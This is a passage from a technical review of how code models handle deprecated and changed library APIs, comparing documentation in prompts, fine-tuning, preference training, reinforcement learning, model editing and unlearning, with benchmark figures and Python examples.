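All these maintainers have an interest in good results because they want developers to choose their products. They also picked the tasks and wrote the documentation with those products in mind. Vercel did publish a finding that went against its original plan, as it had expected skills to perform best. Schmid and McDonald also acknowledge that users have to update skills by hand, and that an old skill left in a project could eventually do more harm than good. A skill that still recommends last year's development kit would put outdated advice in the prompt, causing the same problem it was meant to correct.

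The tests also focus on calls that the models had not learned. Nobody seems to have measured how often a current agent uses deprecated APIs on the same tasks with and without documentation. Google comes closest, but its test covers only one change of library, which its skill explicitly describes.

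## Why code can be wrong with the right documentation in the prompt

Models can write failing code even when the prompt contains the right documentation. A model may have learned an older way to use the call and follow that instead of the documentation. It may also try to follow the documentation but get a detail wrong. Telling the model to trust the documentation over its memory could prevent the first kind of error, but would do little to prevent the second.

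### A conflict over one parameter

Suppose a user of NumPy 2.4 wants the median of `x`, and the prompt contains the current page for `np.percentile`. The page lists the parameter `method`, but years of public code use `interpolation`, which NumPy has removed. A model might write any of these lines:

```python
np.percentile(x, 50, interpolation="nearest")   # fails: removed parameter
np.percentile(x, 50, method="closest")          # fails: invented value
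np.percentile(x, 0.5, method="nearest")         # runs, but is not the median
np.percentile(x, 50, method="nearest")          # correct
```

The model reverts to what it learned in training only in the line with `interpolation`. The line with `"closest"` uses the new parameter, but with a value that NumPy doesn't accept. The line with `0.5` computes the 0.5th percentile, which is almost the smallest number in the data, and it would pass a test that only checks whether the code runs.

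Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, give a definition of such conflicts that researchers can test. They first ask a model M a question q on its own and record the answer,

y = M(q).

They then add a context c that contradicts the model's first answer, y, and check whether the new answer, M(c, q), follows the context or repeats y. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on the model, because the documentation contradicts nothing in a model that never learned `interpolation`.

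In one experiment, three small Llama 3 models solved Python problems, were told that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated, and were asked to solve the problem again. All three mostly kept using it, although the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models followed the prompt more often than the 1-billion-parameter model. Naming a replacement function did not help much. The largest model often used both the old function and the new one, and answers that did switch were less likely to be correct than when the prompt only mentioned the deprecation.

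The deprecations in this test were made up, so its results are weaker evidence that models ignore documentation in the prompt than results from real updates would be. Python is very unlikely to deprecate one of its operators, and a model that ignored the deprecation notice still produced a working program.

### 270 real updates

Ashik and colleagues ran that test with their 270 updates from release notes (45 deprecated or removed APIs, 128 modified and 97 new). The updates all came from releases after December 2023, and all 11 models had earlier training cutoffs. The models were three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, four sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

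Each prompt asked for a short, complete program demonstrating the updated API. In one condition, the prompt added only a note about the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and users should call `numpy.histogram` directly. In the other, it also included the API's documentation, with the signature, parameters and usage notes. For a deprecated API, this was the documentation of the replacement. The researchers then ran each program on the release that introduced the change.

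They used two measures:

adoption rate = programs that use the update at least partly / all programs

executable rate = programs that run / programs that use the update at least partly.

Given only the notes on the 45 deprecated APIs, the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama used the replacement in 7 programs (a 16% adoption rate), and 1 of those 7 ran (a 14% executable rate). With documentation, it used the replacement in 40 programs (89%), and 26 of those ran (65%).

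Documentation raised the average adoption rate across all models from 74.64% to 92.87% and the average executable rate from 42.55% to 66.36%. The table gives the averages for each kind of update.

| Kind of update | Adopted, note only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, note only | Ran, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Modified | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
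| New | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |

The executable rate leaves out programs that ignored the update, so it overstates how often users would get what they asked for. Across all 2,970 programs, about 34% used the update and ran when the prompt had only the note. Documentation raised this to 58%, but the remaining 42% ignored the update or failed to run.

Given documentation, GPT-4o mini did best overall, with an adoption rate of 98.6% and an executable rate of 76.6%. Within a model family, larger models tended to adopt updates more often, but their programs did not reliably run more often. On modified APIs, DeepSeek-Coder's adoption rate rose from 72% for the smallest version to 91% for the largest, while its executable rate was 63% for the smallest version, 73% for the middle version and 68% for the largest.

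### Why modified APIs were hardest

Documentation helped least with modified APIs, where it raised the executable rate by 14 points, compared with 32 for deprecated APIs and 26 for new ones. It seems to have hurt GPT-4o mini, which wrote 94 working programs for the 128 modified APIs from the notes alone and 87 with documentation.

Ashik and colleagues suggest that a modified API creates the strongest conflict because the function looks the same and only a detail of its use has changed. A model that sees `np.percentile` in the prompt has a familiar way to finish the line. For a deprecated API, the prompt names a different function, which the model often already knows. The researchers note that 27 of the 45 deprecation cases predate December 2023, so the replacements apparently existed by then. A new function has no older version for the model to remember, although a similar function may interfere.

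The scoring also made modified APIs harder to pass. A program had to use the part that changed, so `np.percentile(x, 50)` would not count as adopting a change to the `method` parameter, even though the line is correct in every release. That requirement is fair when the task is to demonstrate the change, but in ordinary work it is often right to leave out an optional parameter.

The gap between modified and new APIs is also inconsistent across models. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama had an executable rate of only 14% on modified APIs, and without it the averages for both groups are about 63%. All four DeepSeek-R1 models did better on modified APIs than on new ones, while the other seven models did worse. But when the models were also prompted to check their code, all 11 had a lower executable rate on modified APIs. This is fairly convincing evidence that modified APIs are harder for these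 models, though conflict is only one possible reason.

### Asking the model to check its own code

Ashik and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt that contained the documentation. The first was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model had to analyze the update and the documentation in writing before producing any code.

The other was self-checking, which they call self-reflection. For deprecated APIs, the prompt told the model to verify that

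- the deprecated function did not appear in the code,
- the replacement had all its required parameters,
- the code used no unsupported or invented arguments, and
- the code was valid Python that would run.

If any check failed, the model had to rewrite the program. It never ran the code, so it could only find mistakes by rereading it.

Chain-of-thought raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to 67.9%, and self-checking raised it to 73.9%. The combined gain is 7.5 percentage points, 6 of them from self-checking. Ashik and colleagues report it as 11.33%, which is relative to the starting rate. The share of all programs that used the update and ran rose from 58% to 67%.

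A few models account for most of the gain. On modified APIs, almost half of the average improvement came from the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, which went from 14% to 64%. On new APIs, the four DeepSeek-R1 models accounted for nearly 90% of the improvement. Three of them improved by about 30 points each, while the seven models from other families gained about 2 points on average.

Ashik and colleagues think that self-checking works because a model verifying finished code can notice mistakes it missed while writing. That may well be part of the reason, but the self-checking prompt also ended with an instruction to output only the final program, and the researchers used text patterns to extract the code from each answer. Answers that were easier to extract could therefore have raised the score even if the models found few mistakes. Testing a prompt with that instruction but no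 checks would show how much the instruction mattered.

Compiler errors can give a model information that rereading cannot. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to write small Rust programs that needed recently changed library functions. They returned any compiler errors to the model for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of programs that did not compile and the share that passed the tests.

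| Model | Did not compile, no feedback | Did not compile, with feedback | Passed tests, no feedback | Passed tests, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65.0% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

These gains are much larger than those from self-checking, but the two are only roughly comparable because the Rust study did not test documentation, used newer models, and started with more errors to fix. It does show that strong models could use most of the changed functions correctly once shown what was wrong.

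### How many failures were old habits

Conflict with learned knowledge does not appear to be the main problem, because most of the failing programs had adopted the update. Ashik and colleagues sorted the 976 programs that still failed with documentation, chain-of-thought and self-checking. In 781 of them, the model had adopted the update but the program did not run. In the other 195, the model had not adopted the update. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts.

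| What went wrong | Programs | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Update not adopted** | | |
| Ignored what the update required | 82 | 8% |
| Used only the old API | 32 | 3% |
| Mixed the old and new APIs | 24 | 2% |
| Invented an API, or another problem | 57 | 6% |
| **Update adopted, but the program failed** | | |
| Wrong parameters | 208 | 21% |
| Wrong assumption about what the API does | 125 | 13% |
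| Missing setup or unsuitable surrounding code | 74 | 8% |
| Error unrelated to the update | 374 | 38% |

Of the programs that did not adopt the update, 16.4% used only the old API, while 42.1% ignored the update. Including the mixed programs, 56 of the 976 failures, or about 6%, clearly used old code.

The true share is probably higher, because errors in other categories can also come from relying on older API usage. In one program classed as ignoring the update, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use NumPy's new function `np.unique_values`. It called the long-established `np.unique` instead and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. This looks very much like falling back on a familiar call. A wrong parameter may also be one that an earlier release accepted, and a wrong assumption about behavior may have been true before the update.

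Even if every program in those three categories reflected old knowledge, the total would be 471, or 48% of the failures. Old knowledge therefore accounts for between 6% and 48% of them. Many of the failures were incorrect uses of the new API or ordinary programming errors, so the abstract's conclusion that outdated patterns persist despite the documentation describes only part of the problem.

A record of each library's releases, like the one Cipollone and colleagues built, could narrow the range by separating old parameters such as `interpolation` from ones the model invented.

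The researchers sorted only the failures that remained after self-checking, and the prompt for deprecated APIs had told the model to look for the old function. Without that check, old calls may well have been more common among the failures. Another model, GPT-5 mini, made the judgments, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of the adoption decisions they checked. The 8.6% disagreement rate is higher than the 6.6% of programs that GPT-5 mini judged not to have adopted the update, so the figures for the small categories in the table are rough.

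When the prompt named a deprecated API's replacement, documented it and asked for it, even these small, older models almost always used it. With documentation and self-checking, only 3 of 495 programs failed to switch, and 2 of those mixed the old and new calls. But about a fifth of the programs still failed to run.

### Mistakes with unfamiliar libraries

Testing models on libraries they have never seen is another way to separate misuse of the documentation from conflict with what the model remembers, since it has no older version to remember. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two Python libraries released in 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, and models whose training data was unlikely to include the tested versions. The prompt gave the signature and a description of every function needed for the task, so a failed search could not cause errors.

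DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, solved 29.95% of the numba-cuda tasks without the right specifications in the prompt and 39.04% with them. On ndonnx, its success rate rose from 27.22% to 37.87%. Most tasks remained unsolved even with the specifications. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to functions that the models left out or called incorrectly.

In one of their examples, the description of `ndonnx.multiply` said that at least one input must be an ndonnx array. A small DeepSeek model passed it an ordinary array without converting it first. In another, the signature of `ndonnx.where` listed three arguments, and the model supplied only one:

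```python
ndonnx.where(y == 0)                  # what the model wrote: fails
ndonnx.where(y == 0, fallback, q)     # use the fallback where y is zero
```

Both mistaken calls would run in NumPy, where `np.multiply` accepts ordinary lists and `np.where` accepts a condition alone. The model may therefore have treated ndonnx as if it were NumPy, rather than read the documentation carelessly. If so, what it had learned about NumPy caused the errors, even though there was no old version of ndonnx to revert to. An instruction to ignore outdated knowledge would probably not prevent such errors, because that knowledge is still correct for NumPy.

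Liu and colleagues also sorted the failures in NovelAPIBench, their test of new and changed functions, by type. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had complete information about the right function, it still failed 100 of 348 tasks. In 33 cases, it chose the wrong function or avoided the right one. In another 37, it called the function acceptably but made a mistake in the surrounding code, such as preparing the input incorrectly. The remaining 30 were import, syntax, parameter and data-type errors.

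### Programs that run and are still wrong

Ashik and colleagues counted a program as correct if it ran, so they would have accepted the line that uses NumPy to compute the 0.5th percentile. The share of correct programs is therefore presumably lower than the executable rate.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models repair code after documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database SQLite. Many of the changes caused no error. For example, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` might print `3` after an upgrade. Another might add up prices more accurately than before, so its totals no longer match a company's records.

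In one part of the study, models wrote whole programs, some of which were wrong but ran without an error. Comparing the output of these wrong programs with the requirements on typical inputs missed 52% of those from the open model gpt-oss-20b and 71% of those from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Adding one unusual input based on the release note reduced these shares to 11% and 48%. GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs were much harder to catch, though it wrote few of them.

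These percentages describe only wrong programs, so they can't be used to correct the executable rate, but they do show that running without an error is weak evidence that a program handles a change correctly. Chen and colleagues also had models write their own test inputs before making a repair. This helped less than the single input from the release note, and no model's improvement was statistically significant. A model that overlooks a change while writing code may overlook it again when choosing what to test.

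### Evidence from newer models

Ashik and colleagues' 66% figure is not a good estimate of how often current models succeed with documentation. They tested models trained before December 2023, and 118 of the 270 updates in their test came from SciPy. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

The closest evidence on newer models suggests that the strongest ones do much better. In the Next.js maintainers' test, four of the 12 model-agent combinations passed every task with the bundled documentation available, though they may have needed a second try at some. The four used GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two weakest models still failed more than a third of the tasks, but the test doesn't show whether they misread the documentation or never opened it.

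In Vercel's earlier test, the agent that was told to use the documentation skill nearly always did so, but it still failed about a fifth of the tasks. Judging by the detailed results, most of those failures involved code that built correctly but then failed a test.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and four other models on 300 tasks with fast-changing Python libraries such as LangChain. Their system retrieved documentation, wrote the code, then compiled it and corrected any problems it found. Compared with a plain prompt, it reduced library-related errors by 38% to 55%, depending on the model, so roughly half remained. Some of these may have occurred because the search missed the right page, whereas Ashik and colleagues supplied that page for every task.

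## Updating what the model has learned

Documentation has to be in the prompt every time, and a model can still misuse it. The alternative is to change the model's weights so that it writes the current API call without needing the documentation.

A good update should work in code that the model did not see during the update, leave the model's use of other APIs intact, and still let the model write the old call for projects that need it. Researchers have tested the first two requirements in some detail but have hardly tested the third.

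### Filtering old code and training again

The most thorough approach would be to delete deprecated calls from the training data and train a new model. Lin and colleagues consider retraining too slow and expensive to keep up with frequent API changes. Even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²³ arithmetic operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The next library release would then make the new model out of date. For example, a filter built for NumPy 2.4 would have kept every use of `np.fix`, which NumPy deprecated in version 2.5.

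Newer training data does not solve the problem unless it is filtered. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder and Google's CodeGemma still wrote outdated calls, even though maintainers had deprecated every call in the tests before either model's training data ended.

Filtering outdated calls out of the training data has its own problems. A list of deprecated names misses functions whose behavior changed but whose names didn't, and deleting a whole file because of one old call also deletes everything else the model could learn from it. Filtering also can't add examples of the replacement. If the replacement is only a few months old, deleting the old calls may leave the model with almost no examples of how to do the task.

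The filter would also harm users of older versions. A model that had never seen `np.trapz` could not use it in a project on NumPy 1.26, which lacks the replacement. It would also be worse at updating old programs, because it would not recognize the calls it was supposed to replace. Labeling the training code by library version would avoid both problems. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of code models trained with and without such a filter or such labels.

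### Training on pairs of old and new calls

Fine-tuning is cheaper. It continues the training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 32,768 numbers together, less than 1% as many.

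In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on real API changes. They compared signatures in releases of six Python libraries from around the start of 2023 with those in later releases, and found about 6,000 changes. They then searched GitHub for code that used the changed calls and kept the 220 calls with at least 15 usable examples. This step removed more than 96% of the changes, which suggests that fine-tuning is limited in practice by how few examples most changed calls have.

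For each of the 3,300 examples, the DeepSeek-V3 model wrote the call once with the old signature and once with the new one. Ten pairs per call went into training and five into testing. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new version and raises its probability. Preference training uses both versions and teaches the model to favor one over the other. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair is

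−log σ(β [log(p(new) / p₀(new)) − log(p(old) / p₀(old))]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly the model responds. At the start, p equals p₀, the bracket is zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new call and halves that of the old one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. Two related methods, ORPO and SimPO, make a similar comparison without the original model.

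The table averages the results for five models with 6.7 to 8 billion weights. The completion score is BLEU, which measures how much the model's text overlaps with the expected text, on a scale from 0 to 100. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems unrelated to the updates.

| Training | Completion score on updated calls | HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 40.6% |
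| Fine-tuning | 23.6 | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 14.6 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 25.1 | 37.2% |
| ORPO | 24.1 | 36.2% |
| SimPO | 25.7 | 37.3% |

The training carried over to test snippets that were not in the training set, and the trained models outscored much larger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.3 BLEU). But nobody ran the code, and a BLEU score of 25 does not show how many calls were correct, because a call with the right parameters but different variable names scores badly.

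A multiple-choice test is easier to interpret, since the models had to pick the correct call from four options and guessing would score 25%. SimPO raised the scores of the two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 by only 5 to 7 points, to between 33% and 38%. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 31% to under 8% with every method because it stopped following the instructions. Training models to complete calls apparently did little to help them recognize correct ones.

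Wang, Chu and colleagues describe the damage to general coding as minor, with most methods losing no more than 10%. They base this on whether a model solves a problem within five attempts. The losses are larger on the first attempt, which is what a user usually sees. Llama 3.1's first-attempt success rate fell from 51.8% to between 37.3% and 44.3%, depending on the method.

Lin and colleagues point out that HumanEval is also a weak test of side effects because it doesn't check whether the model still uses other library functions correctly.

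In a further experiment with one of the Qwen models, 10 examples per call gave most of the benefit, and using 20 or 50 improved results little. The model learned object methods less well than ordinary functions. To complete `x.reshape(`, it first has to infer the type of `x`.

Wang, Chu and colleagues did not test requests for code that targets an old library version. Preference training may well do the most harm on these requests, because it explicitly lowers the old call's probability regardless of which release the project uses.

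### Learning a signature without learning to use it

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only on the description of a library change does not work as a way to teach it the change. Such training would be convenient because maintainers publish the description at once, while examples in public code take months to appear.

Researchers had GPT-4 invent 161 updates to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` parameter for NumPy's `argsort`, so that no model could have seen them. GPT-4 also wrote 670 programming tasks for which the updates were useful. A solution counted as using the update only if it passed all the tests with the updated function and failed at least one with the original.

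The models received one update at a time, either as a docstring (the description that accompanies a function) or as worked examples. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The prompt included the update only for the results in the second column.

| Model | No update | Docstring in the prompt | Trained on the docstring | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
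| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the docstring made no measurable difference, although putting the same text in the prompt helped. Training on examples of the update worked better than either method. Six examples per update were enough: two of the update itself, each used twice, and two of an unrelated update.

Part of that gain came from learning the style of the benchmark. In a separate test on fewer tasks, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 went from 2.6% to 34.8% when trained on the usual examples. It reached 9.6% when trained only on examples of other updates, so about a fifth of the improvement did not depend on seeing the update being tested. The updates GPT-4 invented resemble one another, and a model can evidently guess some of them.

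Training on examples had severe side effects for two of the three models. On a sample of HumanEval problems, CodeLlama's success rate fell from 39.8% to 17.0% and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's from 67.1% to 37.3%. DeepSeek-Coder v1 improved slightly, and the researchers could not explain the difference. These losses followed a single update, and a library release can contain hundreds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the docstring in its prompt and no training, solved 58.7% of the update tasks, twice as many as the best of the trained models.

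The training objective suggests why a description is not enough. Fine-tuning on a signature raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it in that signature. A model can learn that `method='linear'` appears in the signature that begins `np.percentile(a, q, axis=None`. But in a program, the model might see twenty lines about prices followed by `np.percentile(prices, 50,`, and the training did not require it to connect this call to the signature.

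*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a real library. The paper is mainly about a way to update models released in 4-bit form, where each weight is stored as one of 16 codes. Many slightly different values round to the same code, and the method moves each weight only within the range that rounds to its existing code. The released file therefore stays recoverable, and the operator can subtract the update later.

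For one experiment, the researchers chose a version of cyclopts, a Python library for command-line programs, that was newer than the models' training data. They extracted the signatures of 67 functions and classes and trained Qwen3 models on three listings of each. The training loss fell to 0.33, so the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 72% on average (e^−0.33). By that measure, it had largely memorized the library. But when the researchers asked questions in ordinary language, such as the name of a function's second parameter, the model with 4 billion weights was right 2.7% of the time.

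They then added sentences that stated the parameter order in prose, without using the wording of the test questions. Accuracy rose to 31–35% across the three model sizes tested. The text contained the same facts as before, only expressed in more varied ways.

Two further tests were closer to programming. One gave the model an unfinished call and checked whether it assigned the correct parameter name a higher probability than several alternatives. Guessing would score 10.6%. The other asked the model to complete a call, setting only one specified parameter.

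| Qwen3 model | Ranked the right name first, before training | After training | Wrote the right call, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 19.2% | 28.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 billion | 14.3% | 37.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 8 billion | 14.8% | 37.4% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

The writing test measures how well these models follow instructions. Even the untrained models failed it on Python's standard library, which they certainly knew. They scored between 0% and 7.1%, mostly because they ignored the instruction to set a single parameter. Liu, Lu and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that the models knew the parameters but could not use them. The docstring results in CodeUpdateArena are better evidence of memorization without use, because the same models could solve some of those tasks when given the text.

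The training seems to have hurt the models' knowledge of other APIs. On 56 questions about the standard library, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the right name first 25.0% of the time before training and 17.9% afterward. That is a difference of four questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In another experiment, Liu, Lu and colleagues trained a model separately on each of eight Python libraries. Accuracy in picking the correct call rose by about 11 points for seven of them, but by only 2.7 points for `requests`, the library the model had known best. The training loss for `requests` fell as much as for most of the others. One library is too few to establish that familiar libraries are harder to update, but the result shows that a falling loss does not prove the update worked, and that the calls themselves must be tested.

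### Rewarding use of the update in the prompt

*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains models to make better use of an update note in the prompt, rather than to store API changes in their weights. The same training could therefore in principle work for changes that nobody has announced yet.

One training set has about 2,000 examples based on the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Each example contains the library's name, the target version, a note about the change, and a piece of code in its old and new forms. The model receives everything except the new code, which it has to write.

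The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward r. With an algorithm called GRPO, the training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

An answer earns or loses 1 point for following the required format. The rest of the reward depends on its edit similarity s to the expected code, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for very different ones:

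- code with invalid syntax gets −2,
- valid code gets 3.5 × s − 1.5, which lies between −1.5 and 2.

Suppose the task is to replace `interpolation` with `method` in the line `np.percentile(prices, 50, interpolation="nearest")`. The correct line gets a reward of 2. The old line has 50 characters, and correcting it takes 10 single-character edits, so its similarity is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8 under the usual definition of edit similarity. A model that returns it unchanged therefore still gets a reward of 1.3. The advantage corrects for this if at least one of the eight answers is better, but if all eight leave the line unchanged, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

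A stricter reward, which gave a score of 2 only for an exact match, raised success by 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 for edit similarity. Exact matches are rare, so all eight answers often received the same reward.

The researchers tested the models on CodeUpdateArena and included the update in the prompt. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO, and HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough tests.

| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
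|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion weights), untrained | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| ReCode with GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| ReCode with DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7 billion weights), untrained | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| ReCode with GRPO | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| ReCode with DAPO | 63.6% | 68.9% |

The models practiced by rewriting short pieces of code for real updates, and the ability carried over well to the test, which involved writing new functions with invented updates. The trained Qwen2.5-Coder even scored higher than the 32-billion-weight version without this training, which scored 75.7%. General coding ability declined much less than it did with fine-tuning on the same examples.

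But the scores are higher than those in the original CodeUpdateArena study partly because Wu, Yao and colleagues counted every solution that passed the tests, whether or not it used the update. In the original study, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 passed the tests in 46.8% of cases without any information about the update, and used the update in only 3.2%. Some of ReCode's improvement may therefore come from better programming in general. Counting only the trained models' passing solutions that use the update would show whether it does.

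ReCode still needs someone to find the right update note and put it in the prompt. NovelAPIBench, discussed earlier, similarly found that fine-tuning made models better at using documentation, but that they still did very poorly without it.

This approach has an advantage over the others for old versions because it does not tie the model to one particular call. A user on NumPy 1.26, for example, could supply a note for that release. However, ReCode trains models only to rewrite old code as new code, which might make them modernize code too readily, though the paper does not test this.

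### Editing one call at a time

Model editing aims for a smaller change. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on the deprecated calls that three small models wrote consistently. An edit starts from one unfinished function x and the line y that should follow it, with the replacement call. The researchers then tested the edited model on four kinds of input:

- the same function,
- a version of it that GPT-4.1 had reworded without changing what it does,
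- a different real function in which the original model also wrote the deprecated call,
- similar code that involves neither call, where the model should write what it wrote before.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns give the share of completions with the replacement call, and the last gives the share that kept the original model's call.

| Method | Same function | Reworded | Different function | Unrelated code unchanged |
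|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| A-GRACE | 96.2% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 97.8% |
| LoRA | 24.0% | 17.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |

Researchers developed MEMIT and similar methods to edit facts such as "the president of the United States is X." These methods look for where the model associates a subject with a fact and change the association there. *CodeUpdateArena* left them out because API changes do not have this form, and *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls them fundamentally inapplicable to code. Lin and colleagues tried them with the preceding code in place of the subject, and the results support that judgment. A least-squares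 call can follow thousands of different pieces of code, so there is no single subject to look up.

GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory. It applies a correction when the model's internal state is close to a stored one. This fixes the function used in the edit but almost nothing else. A-GRACE also recognizes reworded versions of that code, but it still failed in more than half of the functions that differed from the edited one.

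AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that makes larger changes to the parts of the model that matter more for the new call. Of the original ten methods, its updates carried over best to other code, but they also altered about half of the unrelated completions. Ordinary LoRA did so badly that poor settings are a likely cause. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times the one in *CodeUpdateArena*, where LoRA worked reasonably well.

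To reduce AdaLoRA's side effects, Lin and colleagues restricted it to certain layers, the successive stages of computation in a model. They measured how sensitive the loss L on the replacement call is to the n adjustable weights w in each layer i:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)².

Layers with high scores for every API presumably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. Of the remaining layers, it edits those that matter most for the API being updated. In Qwen2.5-Coder, it froze 8 of the 36 layers and edited another 8. The share of unrelated completions that stayed the same rose from 49.2% to 88.1%, and success in different functions did not fall. An edit took 3.8 seconds on average on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

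The edited models often used the right call but wrote the rest of the line differently from the programmer. In different functions, 74% to 84% of AdaLoRA-L's completions contained the replacement call, depending on the model, but only 10% to 21% matched the programmer's whole line. Some of the lines that didn't match would also have worked, but the test did not run them, so the number is unknown.

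A larger doubt is whether a model can take many edits without losing its general coding ability. Lin and colleagues measured side effects per edit and found little change, with Qwen2.5-Coder scoring 46.9% on HumanEval before editing and 46.3% after. Liu, He and colleagues later applied AdaLoRA-L to dozens of API pairs, and HumanEval scores fell from 51.8% to 4.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 31.7% to 7.3% for StarCoder2, and from 57.3% to zero for DeepSeek-Coder. An accumulation of small side effects is a more plausible explanation than unfamiliarity with the method, since three people worked on both papers. Such accumulation would be a serious problem for a technique meant to keep up with changes across whole libraries.

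Liu, He and colleagues propose unlearning instead. Editing teaches a model to write one particular replacement, while unlearning only makes the deprecated call less likely. Leaving the replacement open suits code completion, where several continuations may be reasonable. Of the eight methods they compared, Gradient Difference had the best overall balance. It raises the model's loss on completions with the deprecated call and lowers it on other completions that the model had written for the same code. In functions not used for training, the share of completions with the deprecated call fell from 31% to 4% on average across three small models, and the share with the replacement rose from 17% to 23%. HumanEval scores changed by less than one point. However, a model that has unlearned `torch.lstsq` is poorly suited to a project on PyTorch 1.7, where that function is not deprecated.

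### Keeping the old call available

The editing and unlearning tests could not have detected harm to users of old versions. All their prompts about deprecated calls came from functions where the programmer had used the replacement, so the old call was never the right answer, and an edit that erased `torch.lstsq` completely would have received a perfect score.

Keeping the update separate from the model is one way to serve both groups. LoRA's matrices B and A can stay in their own file, and a coding tool could add them for a project on NumPy 2.4 and leave them out for one on NumPy 1.26. *In-Cell Learning* offers the same choice for 4-bit models, with a method that restores the released weights exactly. It is less clear how this would work for a project with 50 libraries, each pinned to its own release. The tool would have to combine many updates, and the problems with repeated edits suggest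 that these updates could interfere with one another.

A model also has to retain earlier updates as it learns new ones. When Liu, Lu and colleagues taught a model six sets of facts one after another, it retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set after training on the last. Mixing some of the earlier material into each new round raised this to 84.8%. For APIs, this approach would mean keeping examples from past releases and training on them again with every update.

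The other way is to put the version into the training examples. CodeSync already has an old and a new form of every call, so the preferred answer could be the old form when the prompt names the old release and the new form when it names the new one. ReCode could reverse some of its examples so that the model is also trained to rewrite new code for an older library. Neither study tried this. Researchers could test whether it works by running GitChameleon 2.0, whose problems each name a release from 2014 to 2023, on the same model before and after an update.

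## Detecting and repairing outdated calls

A tool can also correct the code a model writes without changing the model. The simplest way to detect an outdated call is to look it up in a table that pairs old calls with their replacements, such as `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues used their 145 pairs this way to measure deprecated usage and to decide which completions to repair.

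### Recognizing a call in Python

Searching a file for the text `torch.lstsq` is not enough, because Python programmers can write the same call in several ways.

```python
import torch as t
from torch.linalg import lstsq

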